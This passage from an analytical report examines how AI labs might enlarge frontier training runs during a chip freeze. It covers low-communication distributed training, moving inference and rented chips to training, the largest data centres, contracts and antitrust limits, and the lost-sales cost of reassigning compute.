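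The simulation's assumed failure rate is pessimistic. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, or one for every 5.8 years of chip time. At that rate, a run on 1.2 million chips would be interrupted about as often as the simulated run on 200,000, and an elastic run would have a goodput of around 85%. Failures would then make a run on a million chips more expensive but wouldn't rule it out.

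### Training across several sites

A lab with fast enough links between its data centers can train across them in the usual way, exchanging gradients at every step. Google said it trained Gemini Ultra like this in 2023, and OpenAI has said it pretrained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers. Neither company has published how much this slowed training. Still, these were among the largest runs of their time, so training at several sites is practical for a lab that controls the network between them.

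For slower links, Google DeepMind researchers developed DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which makes the sites exchange results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps without contacting the others. It then reports how far its parameters have moved. With *M* sites, the average movement is:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

θ_start denotes the parameters that all sites started from, and θ_m those that site *m* ended up with. The method updates the shared model using Δ as if it were a gradient, and every site then continues from the updated model. Total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. A later version avoids sudden peaks in traffic by sending a small fragment of the model at a time, but the sites still have to keep pace with each other.

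Douillard and colleagues removed that requirement. In their version, a central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for the others, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens. A site that fails or falls behind no longer stops the rest. With eight separate groups of chips, simulated goodput at 1.2 million chips rose from 58% to 88%.

Models trained this way performed almost as well as those trained the standard way. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for standard training. Results were also comparable at 9 billion parameters and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

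*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the same team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, using 236 times less bandwidth than standard training needs. The model matched the quality of one trained in a single data center. A trillion-parameter model would need about 80 times as much bandwidth on the same schedule, or 170 to 420 Gbps. This is far more than an ordinary internet connection provides, but a cloud company with its own fiber could easily supply it.

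These experiments are far smaller than a frontier run. The 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times less than the central estimate for GPT-6 Astra. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker et al., 2025) notes that most research on the method has compared how well models predict text, and that little research has examined how it affects performance after fine-tuning.

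Other experiments have found some loss in model quality. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on a small language model. With two machines, perplexity rose from 34.1 to 35.4 when they synchronized every 128 steps, and to 36.4 when they synchronized every 512. With four machines, synchronizing every 128 steps gave a slightly better score than standard training, so differences of a few percent may be noise. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) says earlier results show that, for the same FLOP, quality falls as the number of separate groups or the time between exchanges increases.

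Douillard and colleagues found that their method compares better with standard training as models get larger. This is compatible with the other results, because a lab could train a very large model at only a handful of sites. A reasonable guess is that a run spread over two to eight big sites with good links loses less than 10% of its efficiency. A run spread over hundreds of small sites would probably lose much more, and many of those sites couldn't hold a copy of the model.

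### Borrowed and mismatched chips

Separating the sites also makes it easier to use chips that are available only some of the time, such as inference chips at night. In another experiment, Douillard and colleagues used four groups of chips throughout a training run and added more for half of its computation, keeping the total FLOP fixed.

| Extra chips while borrowing | Training time, standard method | Training time, separate groups |
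|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 300% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The standard method got slower with a few borrowed chips, because copying the model to them and exchanging gradients over longer distances took more time than the chips saved. The last column shows the calculated result if borrowed chips work at full efficiency. For example, doubling the chips for half of the work gives 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A real run would probably do slightly worse than this. Model quality didn't noticeably suffer in the experiment.

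The researchers also mixed two kinds of TPU in one run, though the paper is inconsistent about which kinds. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of artificial variation. Waiting for every group left the chips idle 16% of the time. Not waiting kept them busy but lowered the average text score from 54.4% to 51.4% and the vision score from 37.6% to 25.7%. With the grace period, the chips stayed busy and the scores were 55.3% and 37.0%, about the same as with full waiting.

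In principle, the same approach could combine Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium in one run, since the groups of chips exchange only parameters. But the test used two kinds of TPU, which share most of their software, and a model with only 2 billion parameters. A lab would need more evidence before risking a billion-dollar run on the approach.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts need a recent copy of the model and return text and scores, but they don't have to exchange gradients.

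A 30,000-token attempt by a model that uses a trillion parameters per token takes 6 × 10^16 FLOP, the equivalent of five minutes on an H100 running at 10% of its rated speed. With each token and its probability stored in 8 bytes, the result is only 240 kilobytes. So 100,000 H100e spread across the country would together return data at about 0.6 Gbps, which a single ordinary business connection could carry.

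Sending out the updated model takes more bandwidth. A 1-terabyte model takes 27 minutes to send over a 5 Gbps link, so chips on slow links would generate some attempts with an outdated version. Reinforcement learning tolerates this if the delay is short. The start-up Prime Intellect used scattered GPUs to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model released in 2025. INTELLECT-2 is small by frontier standards, but the work of generating attempts is no harder to divide among sites for larger models, as long as each site can hold the model.

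How much would this help a lab? Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If chips reach 10% of their rated speed when generating and 40% when training, the chip time is proportional to:

generation: 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20; training: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

A cluster that does both jobs would spend 57% of its time on generation. If other chips did all the generation, the cluster could train on 35 ÷ 15 = 2.3 times as many attempts in the same time. If the cluster generated at 5% of its rated speed, the factor would be 3.7. Labs also discard some attempts before training, which increases the factor further. Once the other chips generate attempts as fast as the cluster can use them, adding more would help only if the lab also enlarged the training cluster or wanted to choose from more attempts. Scattered chips could make the reinforcement learning part of a run perhaps two to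 five times as large without any change to the main cluster.

Synthetic data, text that a model writes for other models to train on, is at least as easy to spread out because nobody needs it at a particular moment. But it may not use many chips. Writing 10 trillion tokens with the same model takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which about 12,000 H100e running at 10% of their rated speed could do in 100 days. A lab could use many more chips if it let the model reason at length before writing, or kept only a small part of the output. Bandwidth hardly matters, so the number of chips a lab could use is limited by how much useful data a model can write.

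### The largest sites

A single big site avoids most of these difficulties. Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest in September 2026, with about 946 megawatts of IT power. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, the site of Project Rainier, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Both figures are estimates, and Epoch says about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

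At least six American sites have more capacity than the 250,000 H100e that OpenAI described for Astra's pretraining:

| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Approximate capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | More than 470,000 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1.1 million |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Not in Epoch's top three | More than 300,000 |
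| Prometheus (Meta) | Not in Epoch's top three | More than 300,000 |
| Colossus 1 (SpaceX) | Not in Epoch's top three | 276,000 |

The Colossus 2 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The Abilene figure assumes that all the chips there are GB200s. The New Carlisle figure dates from the end of 2025, and the site has grown since. The figures for Atlanta and Prometheus are minimums, because Epoch AI reports that both have held the record for the largest site, and that record already stood at 300,000 H100e in June 2025. There are probably more than six such sites, because outsiders know less about other campuses, especially Google's.

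All of Colossus 2 could deliver about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilization, more than four times the central estimate for Astra. OpenAI could also do a run about four times the size of Astra's at the same site, Abilene, and on the same kind of chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected a run of 2.5 million H100e about two years after its publication, but no single site has room for it. Colossus 2 should reach 1.8 million H100e in early 2027, unless a freeze stops the work. A larger run would need several sites.

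A site may contain more than one cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometers of each other as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. Different companies may also share a site, as Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor do at Colossus 2.

### Which chips are better left on inference?

Most inference runs on general-purpose accelerators that can also train models, but a chip's value for inference differs a lot from its value for training. Generating a token requires reading the stored conversation and much of the model from memory, so a chip with more and faster memory can serve many more users even if its arithmetic is only a little faster.

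*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On this index, one GB300 equals roughly 25 H100s for agentic work, although it has only 2.5 times an H100's 8-bit speed (Nexithon Technologies, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix*, 2026). Memory and communication also explain why the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, 2026).

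A lab that needs more chips for pretraining should therefore take H100s from inference first. It could get 100,000 H100e by moving either 100,000 H100s or 40,000 GB300s. Moving the GB300s would lose ten times as much inference capacity, because 4,000 GB300s can serve agents as well as 100,000 H100s. That ratio depends on the model and the type of work, and will often be smaller. The H100s would also need to be in large, well-connected clusters, as those that labs originally rented for training probably are. GB300s have the same advantage in generating attempts for reinforcement learning as in serving users.

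Newer inference hardware is also becoming more suitable for training. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates GB300s connected in groups of 72 at about 1.9 times the inference capacity per chip of nearly identical chips in groups of eight. This gives companies a good reason to buy tightly connected racks for inference, and pretraining benefits from the same connections.

Some chips are much less flexible. Groq's processors, whose technology Nvidia has acquired, rely on small, fast on-chip memory that suits inference but not the training of large models. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes how Nvidia's Rubin CPX design splits inference between two types of GPU, one for the arithmetic-heavy part and one for the memory-heavy part. Small inference GPUs such as Nvidia's L4 lack fast links to other chips. These exceptions hardly change the national total,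 because TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's large data center GPUs make up most of it.

### Rating the pools

The chips that labs use for experiments are the easiest to add to a pretraining run because they already have the right software and many are in large training clusters. Chips used for recommender systems are harder to judge. Meta trains its recommenders on thousands of GPUs at a time, enough to hold a copy of a very large model, but the servers that rank posts are probably in smaller groups at many sites. Cloud rentals range from single servers to whole campuses. Labs may also hesitate to use rented servers in unfamiliar places, because every site that trains or runs a model needs a copy of its parameters, which someone could steal.

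The ratings below are judgments of technical suitability only. They don't account for contracts, the size of each pool, or the gains from longer runs or newer chips. "Old chips" means A100s and earlier generations.

| Pool | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lab inference | Medium: good for large H100 clusters and 72-chip racks, poor for small groups | High: already runs the lab's models and can generate attempts with few changes |
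| Lab experiments | High: suitable chips, networks and software, though often at several sites | High: can both generate attempts and train on them |
| Cloud rentals | Mixed: high for large clusters with one customer, low for scattered servers | Medium to high: needs enough memory, the lab's software and good security |
| Recommender systems | Low to medium: training clusters may be suitable, ranking servers mostly not | Medium: can generate attempts where a group of chips can hold the model |
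| Old chips | Low: little extra speed, no 8-bit floating point and more machines to fail | Low to medium: useful for smaller models and scoring, inefficient for the largest models |

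## Who could reassign chips to training, and how quickly?

A frontier lab can move its own chips between research and serving customers within days. Parent companies such as Google and Meta could give their labs more chips within weeks or months, but so far they have done this mainly with newly bought chips, which a strict freeze would ban. A lab can get chips from other companies in a month or two if those companies have some to spare, but most cloud capacity is probably under contract for years to come.

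| Rough time needed | Chips that could move | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Days | A lab's own chips for experiments and serving users | Peak demand, and the risk of losing customers |
| Weeks to months | A parent company's chips for advertising and other products | Income from those products, and preparing the chips for training |
| One to six months | Rented capacity with short notice periods | Few sellers, and minimum terms |
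| Up to five years | Most other cloud capacity | Other customers' contracts |

### Chips that a lab already controls

When OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models in August 2026, other experiments took up most of the freed GPUs within a week. OpenAI has also moved chips from research to customers. In March 2025, demand for ChatGPT's new image generator was so high that within days OpenAI had to limit how many images people could make. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had taken compute from research to keep up. Moving chips from customers to experiments should be about as fast. A large pretraining run would need more preparation, because engineers have to connect and test the chips as a single cluster.

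Rental contracts do little to slow these moves. By October 2026, Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and it owes much of that whether or not it uses the chips, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. But many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. This mismatch is a financial risk, as Kahn says, but it also makes Anthropic's chips easier to reassign, because Anthropic pays the same rent however it uses them and has promised most customers no fixed amount of service.

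In June 2026, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of services it had not yet delivered. Even if it had to deliver all of them within a year, they would account for only about 16% of its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. That percentage may have risen since, because Anthropic has been offering discounts to business customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, and each of these contracts obliges it to keep some chips on inference.

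Peak demand is a more immediate limit. A lab needs enough inference chips for its busiest hours, so some are mostly idle at night and on weekends. If average demand is 60% of the peak, 40% of inference chip-hours could go to other work without the lab turning any customer away. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, with about half of its 1.74 million H100e on inference, an average of about 350,000 H100e would have been available. These chips would be free for only part of the day, so they suit reinforcement learning better than pretraining. Labs probably use some of this spare capacity already, which would make the remaining gain smaller.

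A lab also can't reassign every chip that runs its models. Epoch AI notes that a lab may lack operational control over the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models, even if it pays for them, as Anthropic does.

For the rest of its fleet, Anthropic has software, which took years to build, that decides which jobs run on which chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as covering Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs across several clouds. With such a system, a lab that wanted more TPUs for training could move some customers from TPUs to Trainium, so it might not have to cut service by as much as it added to training.

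### Would a lab put training before its customers?

Anthropic's behavior in early 2026 suggests that it would limit customers' use to keep compute for R&D, up to a point. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use Claude in any five-hour period and slowed some accounts at busy times. Yet by Downing's estimate, R&D took more than two thirds of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year.

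Anthropic could presumably have relaxed the limits by moving more chips out of research. It may have moved some without saying so, or had training runs under way that would have been expensive to interrupt. But it rationed a fast-growing product while spending most of its compute on R&D, so it clearly values that research highly.

OpenAI has delayed launches for lack of chips. In February 2025, it initially released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Sam Altman said the company was out of GPUs and would offer the model more widely after adding tens of thousands the following week. OpenAI also closed its Sora video app in 2026. Generating video takes a lot of compute, so the closure must have freed some chips. Without figures for how many were freed or what they were used for, though, the closure is weak evidence of a shift to training.

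In the other cases, labs limited a product because demand exceeded what the available chips could provide. No lab is known to have cut off existing customers on a large scale to enlarge a single training run. During a freeze, labs would have a stronger reason to do so, because they could no longer expect new chips within weeks or months.

### Chips that a parent company controls

Epoch AI's median estimates imply that Meta Superintelligence Labs' portion of Meta's own running chips grew from about 250,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 890,000 a year later. At first glance, Meta's turn toward frontier AI in the second half of 2025 looks like a precedent for taking chips from an established business.

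But Meta's compute for everything else also grew, from about 310,000 H100e to 830,000. The split between the lab and other uses is partly a guess in both years, but compute for other uses would have shrunk only if the lab's share was near the bottom of its range in 2024 and near the top in 2025. Meta most likely strengthened its lab by giving it about half of the new chips, without taking any from its advertising systems, which also got more.

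Microsoft has described a similar practice. On an earnings call in January 2026, chief financial officer Amy Hood told investors that Microsoft first assigns chips to its own Copilot products and research teams. Azure, its cloud business, gets much of what remains. Hood said Azure would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Because Microsoft was dividing new capacity, it didn't have to take chips away from Azure's existing customers.

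Giving new chips to the lab can shift a lot of compute while a fleet is growing quickly. Suppose a company has 1 million H100e, half of them in its lab. If the fleet triples in a year and the lab gets every new chip, the lab grows from 500,000 to 2.5 million H100e without taking any from other divisions. Under a strict freeze, the same lab could at most double, and only by taking every chip from the rest of the company. A freeze that covered only buildings would still let the company give its lab the chips that replace old ones.

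The chips that rank advertisements would probably be the easiest for a parent company to move. Advertisers pay Meta to show advertisements, not to reserve accelerators, so Meta could reassign these chips without breaking a contract for computing capacity. But it could lose advertising income, and it would have to prepare the chips for training. Chips that run office products would be harder to move than advertising chips but easier than chips reserved by contract, since subscribers have paid for a working service but usually not for particular chips.

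Chips rented to cloud customers are much harder to take back. By January 2026, Microsoft had signed contracts for about $625 billion of future commercial revenue, roughly 45% of it from OpenAI. Not all of that was for AI chips, and some of it depended on capacity that Microsoft had yet to build. But Microsoft couldn't simply give its own lab the chips that OpenAI was renting.

Amazon is in a similar position. It was renting about 58% of its Trainium2 capacity to Anthropic at the end of 2025, if those chips accounted for half of Anthropic's power. Google had also made large promises to Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud by November 2026, according to Rijo.

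Google's recent behavior suggests that these promises matter. Despite its huge fleet, it chose to rent GPUs from SpaceX while renting out its own TPUs to Anthropic. Renting from SpaceX may have been easier than taking chips back from existing users, though some of Google's customers may also have specifically wanted Nvidia chips.

Contracts may not fully protect the cloud companies' customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that suppliers with competing AI products could put their own needs first, Forlini reports. But prospectuses list many risks that never materialize, and a supplier that broke a large contract would face a lawsuit and worry its other customers. A supplier could more easily favor its own lab when a contract is up for renewal or lets the supplier delay new capacity.

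### The lease of Colossus 1

A company can quickly gain the use of large numbers of running chips when their owner doesn't need them. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and have access within the month. The site had 276,000 H100e and 340 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. That capacity was nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and slightly more than the amount OpenAI described for Astra's pretraining.

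The fees suggest the full handover took up to two months. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity was increasing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The agreement also covered part of Colossus 2, where Anthropic added chips during June.

SpaceX gave up unusually little by leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Its AI division was moving training to Colossus 2, and SpaceX described the lease as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity", as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports. Bloomberg found that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other sites, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A lab looking for chips during a freeze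 would be unlikely to find another rival with a whole data center to spare.

The lease also moved the chips away from training. SpaceX had used Colossus 1 to develop its Grok models, while Anthropic wanted it mainly to serve Claude subscribers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for its programming tool, Claude Code, and stopped slowing down Pro and Max accounts at busy times. It also raised the output limit for its highest tier of API customers from 400,000 to 800,000 tokens per minute. The lease could still have helped Anthropic's training indirectly, by reducing the pressure to move chips from research to serving customers.

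Anthropic and SpaceX could each end their original agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called it a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The companies have since expanded and lengthened the arrangement. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery under two agreements. Either company can first give notice on one agreement in January 2027, which would end it in early April, and on the other in March, which would end it at the end of May.

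These terms are risky for a tenant that wants to train a frontier model. Ninety days' notice barely covers a three-month pretraining run, and a nine-month run could lose its chips partway through. A freeze would give SpaceX good reasons to use its right to leave, either to take the chips back for its own models or to demand a higher price. Serving customers on rented chips is safer, since a lab that loses some inference capacity can temporarily tighten usage limits.

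### Other rented capacity

The market for large blocks of running chips on short terms may consist largely of one seller, SpaceX, so such capacity may be harder to find than Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 suggests. Three months of the original SpaceX fee comes to $3.75 billion. If Anthropic counts that lease as short-term, SpaceX supplied about three quarters of the $5.0 billion. Google also has a contract with SpaceX, which Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

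Renting takes longer when the supplier still has to install the chips. Meta's $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave became public in late September 2025. Judging from CoreWeave's accounts, Meta was spending at most about a third of the deal's eventual annual rate in the first quarter of 2026. A strict freeze would block deals of this kind. It would also block a large part of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, which came to about $895.4 billion by early November 2026, because that part is for capacity that doesn't exist yet.

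Customers probably hold long contracts for most of the cloud capacity now running. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, calls five-year contracts "typical" for deals like OpenAI's, and Anthropic's agreements last from one to 20 years. Some of these contracts also back loans. According to Epoch AI, investors lent $34.5 billion to finance more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic, and Anthropic's payments on a five-year lease will repay the debt. The lenders would object to ending that lease early.

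In an industry growing this quickly, few contracts are close to expiring. Suppose every contract lasts five years from the day its chips start running, and the stock of chips has tripled every year. When a freeze begins, only chips installed more than four years earlier will come off contract within a year. They make up 1/3^4 of the stock, or about 1%. The same calculation gives the later years:

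| Years since the freeze began | Share of contracts that have expired |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 100% |

Real contracts vary in length, so more capacity would become available early on than the table shows, though many customers would renew. The basic pattern should still hold, with two thirds of the capacity coming free only in the fifth year. The same long contracts could let the labs keep most of the chips they rent now through several years of a freeze.

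A lab that needed more chips quickly could pay another cloud customer to give up its chips early, if the cloud company agreed. It could also buy a company that has chips or long contracts for them. Either deal could move chips years before a contract expired, though a large acquisition would probably take months to complete.

### Could labs pool their chips?

Labs already lease chips from one another without giving the chips' owner access to their models. Pooling chips for one training run would require much closer cooperation, because the partners would have to share their training methods and agree on who could sell the resulting model. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 1.7 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, and all five leading labs together had 3.5 times as much. A joint run could use only part of that, because the labs' chips are of different kinds and spread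 across many places.

American competition law doesn't prohibit joint research. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires this approach for qualifying joint ventures. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing, the Act also limits private damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. A venture that combined the leading labs would still attract close scrutiny, because they are one another's main competitors.

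Labs would take a greater legal risk if they agreed to free chips by cutting service to customers. Each lab may decide on its own to serve fewer users and train a larger model, but if several labs agreed on how much service to cut, a court could see the agreement as competitors restricting output to raise prices, which courts can condemn without weighing the benefits. The safest way for labs to pool chips is probably for one to lease capacity from the others at negotiated prices, with each lab deciding separately what to give up.

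The federal government could override some of these limits. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to put national defense orders ahead of other work. It protects companies from damages if complying with such an order makes them break another contract. In principle, a cloud company could hand over rented chips without waiting years for the contracts to expire. The government would have to justify treating a training run as a matter of national defense, and the displaced customers might sue. The act's powers would also have to be in force, since Congress has renewed most of them only for limited periods.

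The act also gives companies some protection from antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government took until August 2020 to set up such an agreement for medical supplies. A pooling agreement for AI chips would raise harder questions about ownership and security, so it would probably take at least as long, even if the labs wanted it.

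## What would the reassignment cost in lost business?

The largest training run of 2026 used about 200,000 H100e for three months, and renting those chips for that long would cost roughly $0.7 to $1.2 billion. A lab that took them from paying customers would lose about $1.3 to $3 billion in sales. Taking them from its own experiments would not reduce its sales but would slow its research.

A freeze would make chips scarcer and push up the price of using AI. Each chip a lab moved to training would then cost it more in lost sales, but the lab could also earn its current revenue with fewer chips.

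### Two measures of the cost

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative someone gives up. The opportunity cost of using a chip for training can differ a lot from the chip's rent, which the lab owes no matter how it uses the chip.

One measure is the chips' rental value, which is what someone else would pay to use them:

rental value = chips × hours × price per chip-hour

One million H100e for a year at $1.50 an hour comes to 10^6 × 8,760 × $1.50, or about $13 billion.

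The other measure is lost sales, the revenue that the chips would have earned by serving users. It depends on the lab's gross margin, *g*. If compute makes up nearly all of the direct costs of serving customers, then:

revenue = cost of the chips ÷ (1 − *g*)

With a 60% margin, chips that cost $13 billion support about $33 billion of revenue and $20 billion of gross profit. Taking a million H100e from customers therefore costs a lab about $20 billion more than renting another million, so labs prefer to rent more chips for a big run when they can. A strict freeze would mostly remove that option.

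The next table shows both measures for one million H100e over a year, in billions of dollars.

| Price per H100e-hour | Rental value | Lost sales, 40% margin | Lost sales, 60% margin | Lost sales, 85% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 13 | 22 | 33 | 88 |
| $2.35 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 137 |
| $2.74 | 24 | 40 | 60 | 160 |

A three-month run on 200,000 H100e uses a twentieth as many chip-hours, so it costs a twentieth as much. At $1.50 per chip-hour and a 60% gross margin, the rental value is $0.66 billion and the lost sales are $1.6 billion, of which $1.0 billion is gross profit.

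In practice, the rental price and the margin can't vary independently. If a million H100e keep earning $33 billion a year while their rent rises from $1.50 to $2.35 an hour, the margin falls from 60% to 37% and lost sales stay at $33 billion. Lost sales rise with rents only if customers pay more.

### Rental prices in 2026

A price of $1.50 an hour now looks low for anyone renting without a long contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40% in five months. Figures from the compute marketplace Ornn show that prices kept rising over the summer (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). In October, a measure based on actual transactions was quite different from one based on 36 advertised offers (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

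| Date | Price per H100-hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transaction index |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |

These series measure different things, so the drop from September to October may not be real. Ornn's price also ranged from the mid-$2s to more than $3 within a single month. But every reading since March is well above the $1.70 of October 2025. Such an increase is unusual for a chip from 2022, since new generations normally make old ones cheaper. Buyers who couldn't get newer chips turned to H100s.

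Newer chips have become more expensive to rent too. Ornn put the price of Nvidia's B200 at $6.75 an hour in early September, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for late November. If the two figures are comparable, the price per H100e rose from just under $3 an hour to a little over $4. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices on October 1, from $7.15 to $8.50 an hour for a B200 and from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

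Frontier labs usually pay less because they rent in bulk for years at a time. Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour in 2024, partly because TPUs and Trainium chips are cheaper than Nvidia's. A recent long-term deal suggests that such prices haven't risen much. Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Nscale is worth about $100 billion per gigawatt, according to SemiAnalysis' analysts (许, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*). If the payments cover five years and a gigawatt holds 1.2 million H100e, the price is $1.90 per H100e-hour, and it would be lower over a longer term.

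A lab that wants a large block of chips immediately pays far more. Anthropic's original lease with SpaceX costs up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Dividing the full cost by Colossus 1's capacity alone gives $5.70 per H100e per hour. This is an upper limit because it leaves out the chips in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

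Market rental prices are most reliable for quantities that are small compared with the market, and they are a poor guide to the cost of replacing hundreds of thousands of chips. In early 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who had it would not give it up even after prices rose. Conversely, a lab that tried to rent out a million H100e at once would push the price down.

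### What labs earn from a chip

Anthropic earns much more from each dollar of compute than it did in 2025. In the first quarter of that year, it spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By the second quarter of 2026, this had fallen to $0.48. It rose to $0.58 in the third quarter, when revenue was $17.0 billion and compute cost $9.9 billion, based on filing data in Sacra's *Anthropic*.

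Short-term compute accounts for most of that reversal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this compute also helped cut Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable donations, from 19% to 15%.

These ratios include research and training, so they understate what an inference chip earns. The gross margin on serving users is more useful, but estimates of it vary widely:

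- In 2025, Anthropic's gross margin was reportedly 40%. OpenAI's was about the same if one sets its estimated $8 billion of inference spending against the $13.07 billion of revenue that capefearadvisors gives from its audited accounts.
- For the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook (2026) estimated 44% for Anthropic from data on its compute, before the company published its accounts.
- In July, SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's overall gross margin in the 60s and its margin on sales to developers above 80%, according to 许, in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*.
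- After reading the prospectus in October, SemiAnalysis' analysts put the margin on inference at 85%.

PitchBook's estimate is hard to reconcile with the filing. Anthropic spent only 48% of its second-quarter revenue on compute, and most of that went to research. The margin on inference must be well above 52%, unless serving customers involves large costs besides compute. Payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude are one such cost and could explain part of the gap between 85% and the lower figures.

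Revenue per megawatt gives an estimate that does not depend on the margin. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's inference revenue rose from about $16 million per megawatt last year to more than $60 million. A megawatt supports roughly 1,000 H100e, so each H100e serving customers earns about $60,000 a year, or $6.85 an hour. An 85% margin would leave only $1.03 an hour to pay for the chip. That is low even for Trainium chips on long contracts, so the true margin is probably somewhat lower.

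OpenAI earns less per chip. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, The Wall Street Journal reported. If half of the 3.5 to 4 million H100e it probably had in mid-2026 served users, OpenAI earned about $27,000 a year from each of those. The figure is lower if the fleet has grown since then. OpenAI earns less partly because most of ChatGPT's billion users pay nothing.

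For the 200,000-chip run, these averages give lost sales of $1.3 billion at OpenAI, about 11% of a quarter's revenue, and $3.0 billion at Anthropic, about 18%. The example with a 60% margin falls between the two.

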